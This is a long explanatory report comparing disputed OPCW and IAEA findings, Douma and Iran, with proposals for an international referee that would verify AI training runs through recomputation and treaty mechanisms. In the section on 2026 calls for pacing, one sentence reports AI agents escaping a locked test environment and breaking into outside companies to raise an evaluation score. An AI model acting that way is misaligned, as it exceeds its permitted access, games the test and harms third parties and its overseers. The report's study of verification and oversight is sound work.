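# Disputed OPCW and IAEA findings and whether rival states would accept an international referee on AI training

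## How the two inspectorates reach findings, and what an AI training referee would do

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether states keep their promises about chemical weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether they keep their promises about nuclear material. Both have issued findings that the accused state did not accept. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force attacked the town of Douma with chlorine in April 2018, and Syria and its ally Russia rejected the conclusion. IAEA inspectors detected traces of uranium at places in Iran that Iran had not declared to them, and Iran disputes the agency's interpretation of the traces.

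Some researchers have proposed that rival states could agree to limit the training of powerful AI systems and let a neutral referee rule on disputes about what happened in a training run. No state has yet had to accept or refuse such a ruling, so the record of the OPCW and IAEA inspectorates is among the closest evidence available on how a state might respond.

In both systems, staff establish facts, member states vote on whether a government has broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council or individual governments are responsible for enforcement. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) describes a clear division of responsibilities among the OPCW's organs. Public argument tends to blur these roles. For example, "the IAEA found Iran in breach" can refer to a laboratory result or to a vote by diplomats, which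 deserve different kinds of trust.

### The OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 member states run the OPCW through three organs established in *Article VIII*: a Technical Secretariat, an Executive Council and a Conference of the States Parties.

The Technical Secretariat is the OPCW's permanent staff, including the inspectors. The Conference appoints its Director-General for four years, renewable once. Staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government, and governments undertake not to influence them. If inspectors find a problem they cannot resolve with the state concerned, the Secretariat must inform the Council of the "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance". The treaty leaves the member states to decide what to do next.

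Two teams of Secretariat staff did the work in Syria that led to the disputes. The Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) established whether someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to say who. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), at work since June 2019, names perpetrators, a step known as attribution. Russia has considered the IIT unlawful from the start. The IIT works to a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is common among international fact-finding bodies and lower than a criminal court's.

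The Conference elects the Executive Council's 41 members for two-year terms. Africa and Asia hold nine seats each, Eastern Europe five, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and the group of Western European and other states ten; the last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. As a rule, sixteen of the regional seats go to the states with the largest chemical industries. No country has a permanent seat. The OPCW's membership list for 2024–25 includes the United States, China, Britain and France, but Russia held none of the five Eastern European seats.

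The Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 states can block a decision by abstaining. The Council has usually sought consensus. The treaty's negotiators also preferred consensus, but they foresaw differences that nobody could reconcile and wrote majority voting into the treaty for such cases, according to The Trench, a blog on disarmament.

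Any member can demand a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, 31 members, vote to stop it. This rule reverses the burden, because the side that wants to prevent fact-finding has to assemble the majority. Anyone designing an AI referee would also have to choose which side needs the majority, and that choice may well matter more than the size of the governing body.

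### The IAEA

The IAEA was founded in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to make sure that nobody diverts it to weapons. It pursues the second aim through safeguards. A state signs an agreement with the agency, declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors check the accounts by examining records, measuring material and wiping surfaces for particles that a laboratory can analyse. If the particles do not match the declarations, the agency asks the state for an explanation.

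Article XII of the IAEA Statute sets out how an inspector's discovery leads to a political decision. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Statute divides these roles less clearly than the OPCW's text does, because it also gives inspectors the responsibility of "determining whether there is compliance". The formal finding against Iran nevertheless came from the Board. In a June 2025 resolution, quoted in a BBC report that the Saudi Gazette carried, the governors declared that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. They added that the agency was "not able to verify" that no diversion had taken place, which falls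 well short of accusing Iran of building a bomb.

Thirty-five states sit on the Board. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, elects 22 of them by region. The outgoing Board designates the other 13 from the members most advanced in nuclear technology, so the leading nuclear states are almost always present when the Board judges a case. The IAEA's staff, like the OPCW's, may not take outside instructions, though the Statute places them under the Board's authority and control.

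| Body | Members | Votes needed on a matter of substance |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Conference of the States Parties | All member states | Two-thirds of those present and voting, after a 24-hour search for consensus |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41 | Two-thirds of all members (28) |
| IAEA General Conference | All member states | Majority of those present and voting; two-thirds for suspending a member and for financial questions |
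| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | Majority of those present and voting; two-thirds for the budget |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Nine, with no permanent member voting against |

The difference between "all members" and "present and voting" has affected whether resolutions pass. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Under the OPCW Council's rule, a 35-member board would need 24 votes, so the resolution would have failed by one. The June 2025 resolution would also have failed, because eleven governors abstained and two did not vote, leaving at most 22 in favour. The IAEA's lower threshold lets the Board act when many members would rather not take sides, but it also lets an accused government point out that a third of the Board did not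 support the resolution.

### Who enforces a finding

Neither organisation can force a state to comply. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW Conference may suspend the rights and privileges of a member that ignores the Council's request to correct a compliance problem, but it cannot expel the member. It may also recommend collective measures to other members and, in grave cases, must take the issue to the UN. The IAEA Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator.

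Anything stronger needs the Security Council, which can impose sanctions binding on all states or authorise force. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto either. A correct finding against one of the five, or against a close ally, can therefore win the necessary votes at the OPCW or IAEA and still lead to no action by the Council. Referral is also a political choice. Nearly fifteen months passed between the IAEA Board's finding of Iranian non-compliance and its report to the Security Council, the agency's first on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

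Individual governments sometimes act alone, and may not wait for the inspectors. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week after the Douma attack, before the FFM had reached the town.

### Three ways to reject a finding

A government can dispute the evidence by arguing that samples came from the wrong place, that the chain of custody (the record of who held the evidence between collection and analysis) has gaps, or that another explanation fits the facts better. Russia and Syria argued this way about Douma.

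A state can also argue that the body that made a finding had no legal power to make it, whether or not the finding is correct. Russia made this objection to the IIT, and Tehran rejected the legal basis of the September 2026 resolution. Under Article XVII of the IAEA Statute, disputes about the interpretation or application of the Statute go to the International Court of Justice unless the parties agree on another method.

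A government can also refuse to act on a finding by declining to open a site, hand over material or answer questions, whether or not it accepts the laboratory work. Such refusals can also damage later findings, because inspectors who lose access lose continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where nuclear material is.

Governments usually combine these objections, and a government that argues about evidence may simply be unwilling to comply. The objections are still worth separating because their remedies differ. Better sampling or a second laboratory can answer a complaint about evidence. A complaint about authority calls for a mandate that the parties accepted before the dispute began. Neither remedy helps much when a state refuses to accept consequences, and the outcome then depends on how much pressure other states are willing to apply.

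### What an AI training run is, and what a referee would check

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the process that sets them. The computer takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on the batch, and adjusts every parameter slightly so as to reduce that error. One such update is a training step. In its simplest form a step follows the rule

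θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

where θ(t) stands for all the parameters after t steps, g(t) is the gradient (the direction of change that would increase the error fastest, worked out from the current batch), and η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. A training run is a long sequence of these steps on thousands of specialised chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international AI institutions, took 10^26 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, as the mark of a run larger than any yet carried out when its text was written.

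Rival states might want to check each other's training runs if they had agreed to restrain them. Suppose two governments promise to keep training below a certain size, or to leave out certain kinds of data. Each would be safer if both kept the promise, but each could gain a lead by secretly breaking it, and knows that the other is tempted to do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the competing companies as being in this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown. Some of the experts had in mind an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and mutual constraint. Secrecy is the obstacle, because a full inspection of a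 run would expose the parameters and the training data, which companies guard as trade secrets and governments increasingly regard as strategic assets.

A referee who looks at a single step would need to see much less. At regular points in the run, the developer would publish a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties the developer to particular parameters and data without revealing them. A second party with permission to repeat the computation would compare its own fingerprints with the developer's. If they differed, the two would narrow the disagreement to one small operation, and the referee would recompute only that. Computer scientists call this procedure refereed delegation. If the parties to a million-step run agreed on everything up to step 400,000 but disagreed about the next step, the referee would apply the rule to the agreed parameters and the committed batch and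 check which party's result matches.

The OPCW already works under a mild version of this principle, since the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges it to verify in the least intrusive manner possible and to request only the data it needs. The AI referee's task would be far narrower than an inspector's. It would establish one fact, which is only part of what the OPCW's staff do. The states would still decide among themselves whether that fact amounts to a breach and what should happen next.

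No international body had this role in early December 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* said institutions of the kind it proposed could take years or decades to build. A draft AI treaty on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a procedure for disputes. The commentary on the draft's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* says the procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but cuts the time for answering a request for clarification from ten days to five, because digital developments spread so quickly. The draft has no legal force, and the treaty provisions it borrows rely on consultation and good offices and don't involve recomputing anything.

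### The calls for pacing in 2026

Interest in international oversight of AI training grew quickly during 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement had 1,171 signatories in late July and later passed 1,300, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The center also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement and that it did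 not define the pacing mechanisms.

The concern had grown after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, as Axios reported, that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further, arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the plan: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check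 compliance, or what would follow a violation. On the same day Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. An examiner could measure it on a finished model without repeating the training, so a capability limit would not always need a referee to check training steps. The examiner would still have to know that the tested model was the laboratory's strongest, which a single test score cannot establish.

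## The main views on whether a rival state would accept a referee's ruling

Two governments that agree to limit the size of training runs or the ability of finished models will sooner or later disagree about whether one of them has broken the agreement. If a referee rules against one side, that side has to decide how to respond. There are five main views of what would happen. Researchers have argued for some of them in print about AI, while others are inferences from what states did in disputes over chemical weapons, uranium and maritime claims.

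### Power decides

One view is that a major state will reject any adverse ruling on itself or a close ally, however good the referee. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) reviews the inspectorates' record and gives this view some support. After IAEA inspectors found Iran in violation of its nuclear obligations in the 2000s, Security Council sanctions led to the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, which badly weakened it. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's backing for Syria blocked stricter measures at the Security Council. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, it imposed sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

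Wasil concludes from these cases that enforcement depends on what individual states want, especially the most powerful ones, and that an international institution cannot replace their willingness to take part. He credits both inspectorates with giving other governments valuable information, and he notes that states often comply fairly well for decades between periods of friction. He does not argue that accused states always reject findings or that the quality of the inspectors makes no difference. His cases mostly concern what happened after a finding, so they provide little evidence about whether the accused government believed it.

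A more skeptical view comes from writing about international courts. *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (Allison, 2016), published just before a tribunal ruled on China's claims in the South China Sea, predicted that Beijing would follow well-established precedent and ignore the ruling. Rappler, a Philippine news site, quoted Allison's central claim that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in its own view, infringed its sovereignty or national security. The United States and China are both permanent members and the most likely parties to a dispute over a very large training run. If Allison is right, each would decide whether to obey a ruling by weighing the consequences of compliance and defiance, and the referee's accuracy would have little influence on that decision.

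Allison was not writing about AI, so applying his claim to it is an inference. His claim is also somewhat hard to disprove, because any ruling that a great power obeyed can be said not to have touched its vital interests. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* replied that some major powers had rejected both the arbitration and the unfavourable verdict but eventually complied. Similarly, a government could denounce a referee on AI training in public but quietly stop the training run.

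States tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The analysis proposes that anomalies in computing data should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. The suspected state could still keep the inspectors out, and a permanent member of the Security Council could veto any penalty.

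### The inspectorates were not impartial

Russia, Syria and Iran explain the same record as the result of bias. Russia and Syria have accused the OPCW of serving Western governments, and Iran has made similar complaints about the IAEA. If these governments are right, the disputed findings show what happens when states create a body over the objections of the accused, and they are weak evidence of how a state would treat an impartial referee whose mandate it had agreed to.

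The argument has some force even if the findings were correct. A government that expects its rivals to choose the investigators and outvote it afterwards has little reason to treat the result as neutral. If both sides had signed a narrow mandate before any dispute and approved the referee, neither would have those grounds for complaint.

The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow offer a partial precedent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the commission that handled compliance questions under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut the two countries' nuclear arsenals. Diplomats, military officials and technical experts from both sides met confidentially several times a year and decided everything by consensus. The two governments settled their START I disputes through the commission and diplomatic channels. Moscow was willing to work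 within an intrusive system whose rules it had helped to write. But the commission could not rule against either government without that government's consent, so the precedent is more about negotiating than about obeying a referee.

Applying this view to AI is an inference, since the three governments were defending themselves against findings about chemical weapons and uranium. An accused government can also take this position easily, because promising to respect an ideal referee commits it to nothing while no such referee exists. Iran's case gives some reason to doubt the view. Prior consent to a mandate may be necessary for acceptance, but it was not enough for Iran, which had signed the safeguards agreement under which the IAEA inspects it and still disputes the inspectors' conclusions.

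### A finding informs everyone else

A finding can be useful even if the accused state never accepts it. China rejected the South China Sea tribunal's ruling against it, but a commentary on the shipping news site gCaptain said the ruling was valuable because it signaled an international consensus, and predicted that other countries in the region would cite it repeatedly.

Parts of this argument already appear in writing about AI, including Wasil's remark about valuable information. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, turns the idea into a rule. Under that draft, an international agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs confidential unless it determines that a run broke the treaty. If it does, it must give every party enough information to judge the violation independently.

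Game theory helps to explain why the opinion of the accused might not matter. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compare arms agreements to a prisoner's dilemma that the same players face again and again. In the standard textbook version, each government earns R in every round in which both keep the agreement. A government that cheats earns a larger amount, T, for one round. The other then detects the violation and abandons the agreement, and both earn a smaller amount, P, in every later round. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the agreement pays if

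R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, cooperation holds if δ is at least 0.5. The condition requires the other government to detect the violation and respond, whether or not the cheater admits it. Harack and colleagues add that faster detection and response have the same effect as a higher δ, so a referee who rules within days would deter more cheating than one who takes years.

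The argument is weaker if one secret training run could bring a lasting lead, because T might then be 20 instead of 5, and by the same formula δ would have to reach about 0.89. Other governments must also believe the finding and be willing to act on it. In the 2000s, enough of them did to bring Iran to negotiations, whatever Tehran thought of the inspectors' conclusions. The United States and China are much harder to pressure, so the most important audience in an AI dispute may be a single rival government that already has an opinion about who cheated.

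### Anyone can repeat a computation

Much of the argument over Douma concerned samples and witnesses. Samples degrade, witnesses can lie or disappear, and nobody can recreate the original scene for a second team. A training step, by contrast, can be rerun, and a second computer given the same parameters, batch of data and update rule should get the same numbers. The referee's ruling would therefore depend more on arithmetic than on expert opinion, and a state that rejected it would have to explain why independent machines kept reproducing the result.

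This is an inference from how computation works, and no state has tested it. Most of the argument comes from Harack and colleagues. They dispute the common belief that digital checks are harder than physical ones, noting that cryptography already verifies activity across the internet. In their scheme, equipment in a state's data centres produces cryptographic commitments to the code, data and parameters used there. The state later reveals this material inside a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides have inspected and guard together. Software checks whether the material matches the commitments and whether the computation followed the rules. If doubts remained, human assessors could examine agreed parts of the material and report each judgment as a single bit, compliant or not.

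Secrecy makes the scheme tolerable to the state under inspection, but it also limits who can check the ruling. The two rivals, whose agreement matters most, could check far more than other governments. Most of the others would see only a verdict from a sealed building and would have to trust the rivals and their equipment.

Harack and colleagues assume very little trust between the two. They treat each state as a "covert adversary", which tries to demonstrate its compliance while looking for ways around the checks and cheats whenever it expects to get away with it. They make four further pessimistic assumptions:

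- developers can spread the training of large models over many sites with little loss of efficiency;
- better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing power can do;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
- future treaties may have to cover even that work.

Their proposals are therefore meant to work even against considerable bad faith. But they assume a covert adversary, which still wants to avoid getting caught. The model doesn't cover a state that doesn't care about being caught, which is the kind of state the power view predicts.

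The technology is also unfinished. Repeating the same computation can give slightly different results, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists this non-determinism among the problems that verifiers of AI models must control. Protocols such as Verde try to remove that variation from training disputes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for treaty verification, including cryptographic proof of training, were among the least mature. Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, by analogy with IAEA verification, because tamper-proof hardware is an unrealistic standard.

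A more basic objection is that a referee may have no objective way to measure whether a training run is dangerous. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Recomputation avoids this problem because it checks only whether the developer carried out a step as declared, so a government could accept the recomputed result and still deny that the run was dangerous.

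### Rivals should check each other directly

Supporters of the remaining view reject relying on a third party. They argue that the United States and China will trust only what their own people have seen when their security is at risk. The fullest statement of this view is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty text by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either country's inspectors could refuse.

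The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would have a technical body, but the United States and China would each verify compliance separately, using their own intelligence services. The technical body would pass everything it received or produced to both, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to insist on relying on their own analysis. The treaty draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website shares much of the agreement's wording but differs in its approach to verification.

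| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the governing council | The United States and China at first; others may join | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states |
| Vote needed for a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Who receives information on declared runs | The United States and China receive all of it | All parties, but only after the agency determines that a run broke the treaty |

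A dispute under the 2025 agreement would start with a direct complaint from one government to another. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. If that failed, the complainant could take the case to the council, which could call for an inspection of the suspected site within 24 hours by inspectors both sides had approved. If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

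These provisions contain no ordinary referee for disputes between the two leading powers. The council's proactive decisions need consensus, so either founding member could block a challenge inspection of its own sites, and apparently also a formal finding against itself. Each would instead form its own judgement from the shared data. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a party from taking protective action it considers necessary, but they hope rulings will come fast enough for governments to wait for them. A recomputed training step could still serve as evidence, which each side's experts would check for themselves.

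Rival states have accepted direct verification before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén et al.). Similar access could help with AI before the cryptographic tools are ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspection of data centres can often replace technical methods that don't yet exist.

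That access is hard to obtain, though. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection long obstructed arms control, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. The paper also lists American fears of Chinese espionage and Chinese anger over chip export controls among the concerns that could prevent inspections of AI data centres.

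A state can also end the access it has granted. New START, the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, provided for on-site inspections and a joint commission. Russia halted inspections in August 2022. According to Wasil and colleagues, by January 2023, when the US State Department reported Russia's non-compliance, the commission had not met since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation altogether in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could verify the other's compliance as it had before. Direct inspection did not protect the arrangement from a wider conflict, though a common body might not have protected it either.

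### What past agreements show about who inspects

The Alva Myrdal Centre's database allows a rough comparison of common and direct inspection. It covers 99 compliance mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. About 60 people analysed the centre's data over two days in April 2026, and several teams published results.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms and in 53% of the multilateral ones. A body created by the treaty inspected in 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside body in 21%. Institutions have a larger role once suspicion arises. They carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only about a fifth of all mechanisms.

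Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same 99 mechanisms, treat the pattern as support for a purpose-built AI inspectorate. They argue that hundreds of states could not easily coordinate inspections of one another, and that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political. The counts are consistent with the first argument but cannot establish the second, because they cover who inspected and with what access, not how the accused state responded to the findings. Chennery and colleagues instead recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories, with an international inspectorate as the long-term aim.

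Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification was. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the 1987 missile treaty at 53.7. The 2015 Iran deal, which IAEA inspectors verified, scored 48.8, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.8. Multilateral agreements had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks from each other. The United States and China might be in a similar position over AI.

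Thirteen challenge verifications are too few to support a general rule, and mechanisms from the same treaty are not independent cases. The teams also differ on whether the 99 mechanisms come from 31 agreements or 33. Wan and colleagues chose their own weights, and they gave inspectors' independence less weight than the number of mechanisms or the depth of access, which favors bilateral treaties. A high score also does not mean that inspections will last, since New START ranked second and Russia still stopped inspections under it.

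### The factual questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement turns on questions that evidence could answer:

- Have powerful states, or states with a powerful protector, ever accepted an adverse finding, or complied after rejecting it in public? If the power view is right, such cases should be very rare.
- How sound were the objections to the Douma and Iran findings? Real defects in the evidence or the mandate would leave room for a better referee to do better. If the same governments rejected well-supported findings from bodies whose authority they had accepted, impartiality would count for much less.
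- Did the disputed findings change what other governments believed and did, including governments that had not already taken a side?
- How much of a realistic training dispute comes down to an operation that a second machine can repeat? Recomputation cannot settle an argument about chips or training runs that a state never declared.
- When relations between states collapse, who keeps access for longer, an international inspectorate or the inspectors of a rival government?

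## The Douma finding and the objections to its evidence

Russia and Syria's objections to the Douma finding were largely about its evidence, so the case is a reasonable test of whether better evidence would have changed their response. The evidence improved between 2018 and 2023, and Russia's position changed too. Two days after the attack, Russian officers in Syria said they had found no sign of chemical weapons in the town. By April 2019, in written questions that the OPCW (2019) published with its answers, Russia no longer challenged the possible presence of chlorine on the two gas cylinders at the centre of the case. It now argued that someone had put the cylinders there by hand.

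### The attack and the two investigations

Douma lies about ten kilometres north-east of Damascus. In early April 2018, after a five-year siege, it was the last part of eastern Ghouta that opposition fighters still held. According to the IIT's report (OPCW, 2023), talks between Russian mediators and Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that controlled the town, broke down on 6 April, and heavy air strikes resumed that day. On the evening of 7 April, people in Douma began reporting a gas attack on two buildings. Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the next morning.

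The FFM could not enter Douma for two weeks. By the time it did, residents had buried the dead, and Russian military police were guarding both buildings. Inspectors reached the first building on 21 April and the second on 25 April. At the first, a yellow industrial gas cylinder lay on a roof terrace with its nose in a crater, above the floors where 43 people had died. At the second, a similar cylinder lay on a bed in an empty top-floor flat, under a roof with a large hole in it. This report calls the first building the rooftop site (the inspectors' Location 2) and the second the bedroom site (Location 4).

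The FFM interviewed 39 people, sent 44 samples to outside laboratories and commissioned three separate engineering studies. Its March 2019 report found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, according to UN News' *Security Council discusses chemical weapons use in Syria*. The chemical was likely chlorine gas, and the two cylinders were a possible source. The report made no statement about aircraft.

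In January 2021, the IIT began investigating who was responsible. It reviewed over 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, and it engaged ten outside experts and specialists. It also obtained two gas dispersion models, commissioned trials with replica cylinders and had an expert simulate almost 80,000 trajectories. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The report was the team's third, and the three covered five incidents, according to the OPCW's *IIT Coordinator's Remarks* (2023).

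### Chemical traces and the claim of staging

Russia and Syria said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, had staged the attack with Western support. In one version of this claim, they had doused the buildings with household bleach to imitate chlorine gas.

Chlorine gas reacts away within hours, but it attaches chlorine atoms to organic molecules in wood, paint, fabric and concrete, and the resulting compounds last much longer. The laboratories looked for these compounds. Bleach also contains a reactive form of chlorine and can make some of them, so the IIT needed to find compounds that bleach could not easily produce. The OPCW report relies mainly on two signs to tell the gas from bleach.

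One is tetrachlorophenol, a phenol with four chlorine atoms. Phenols, a family of organic molecules, take up chlorine atoms one at a time. Bleach can add three, which gives trichlorophenol. Each added atom makes the molecule less reactive, and the fourth requires chlorine gas in high concentration. The IIT found no scientific report of bleach adding a fourth. Some wood-preserving pesticides also contain tetrachlorophenol, but always together with pentachlorophenol, which the laboratories did not find.

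The other sign is a pair of compounds in conifer wood, trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride. Bornyl chloride forms from a substance that occurs naturally in conifers. According to the IIT, chlorine gas is the only single chemical that would produce both compounds in such wood. The laboratories found both in the support of a water tank in the basement of the rooftop site and in the wooden bed at the bedroom site.

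The distribution of the traces was also consistent with a gas. At the rooftop site, chlorinated phenols were most abundant in the room under the cylinder, less abundant at the edge of the crater and least abundant in the street. A control sample from 20 metres away contained no reportable amount. One laboratory exposed pieces of the wood to chlorine again to see how much unreacted material was left. Trichlorophenol rose about fivefold in the pieces that had already reacted most and a hundredfold in those that had reacted least. By this measure, wood near the floor had been exposed to more chlorine than wood two metres up, as expected of a gas 2.5 times as dense as air.

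To fake this with bleach, someone would have had to treat objects in both buildings with solutions of different strengths. They would have had to apply one chemical to the wood, wait, rinse it thoroughly and apply another. They would also have had to guess which objects the inspectors would sample, and know about a pair of markers that no published study had yet described in chlorinated wood.

The tetrachlorophenol evidence from the rooftop site is weaker than the rest of the chemical evidence because it came from a piece of concrete that a third party, not the FFM, collected on 8 April, before the inspectors arrived. The IIT reconstructed who had held the sample until a laboratory received it in July. At the bedroom site, however, the FFM's own samples of a pillow cover and wall paint contained the compound, and the FFM also collected the conifer wood at both sites. Without the third party's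 sample, the rooftop case would be weaker, but good evidence of chlorine gas would remain.

These results are good evidence against the bleach theory, but they can't exclude the possibility that someone carried a real chlorine cylinder into each building and opened it. Alexander Shulgin, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, pressed this point in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (July 2021), saying that what mattered was not whether chlorine was there "but how it got there in the first place". Investigators had to determine that from the craters and the cylinders.

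### How the cylinders reached the buildings

The best-known case for placement by hand came from Ian Henderson, an engineer on the OPCW's staff. In an assessment that leaked in May 2019, he thought it more probable that someone had placed both cylinders manually than that they had fallen from an aircraft. His assessment matters because he was a specialist with access to the measurements, and because the published FFM report did not discuss his conclusion.

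Much of the disagreement concerns how fast the cylinders hit the buildings. If air resistance is ignored, an object that falls from height h lands at speed

v = √(2gh)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. The energy of the impact grows in proportion to the height. The heights below come from the arguments of the different sides.

| Drop height | Speed on impact, without air resistance | Why the height matters |
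|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 18 m/s | Approximate height of the tallest neighbouring building above the bedroom site's roof |
| 175 m | 59 m/s | Height that matches the damage at both sites in the IIT's simulations |
| 500 m | 99 m/s | Lowest drop that Henderson modelled |
| 2,000 m | 198 m/s | Lowest altitude at which Syrian helicopters cross towns, according to Russia |

Henderson calculated that a cylinder dropped from 500 metres or more would have gone straight through the roof terrace. Because it had not, he concluded that someone had probably put it in an existing crater. The experts consulted by the IIT objected that he gave no reason for choosing 500 metres as the minimum. His calculation would at most show that any drop was from a lower height. The reply to Henderson is convincing on this point, because the IIT's experts found that a fall from 175 metres, with little more than a third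 of the energy of a fall from 500, could produce the observed crater.

He also argued that the cylinder at the bedroom site could not have passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The hole was 166 centimetres long. The IIT's experts estimated that the cylinder and its metal frame were 167.5 centimetres long before impact but only about 150 afterwards, because the roof had bent the fins and torn the tail. That seems to answer this objection too.

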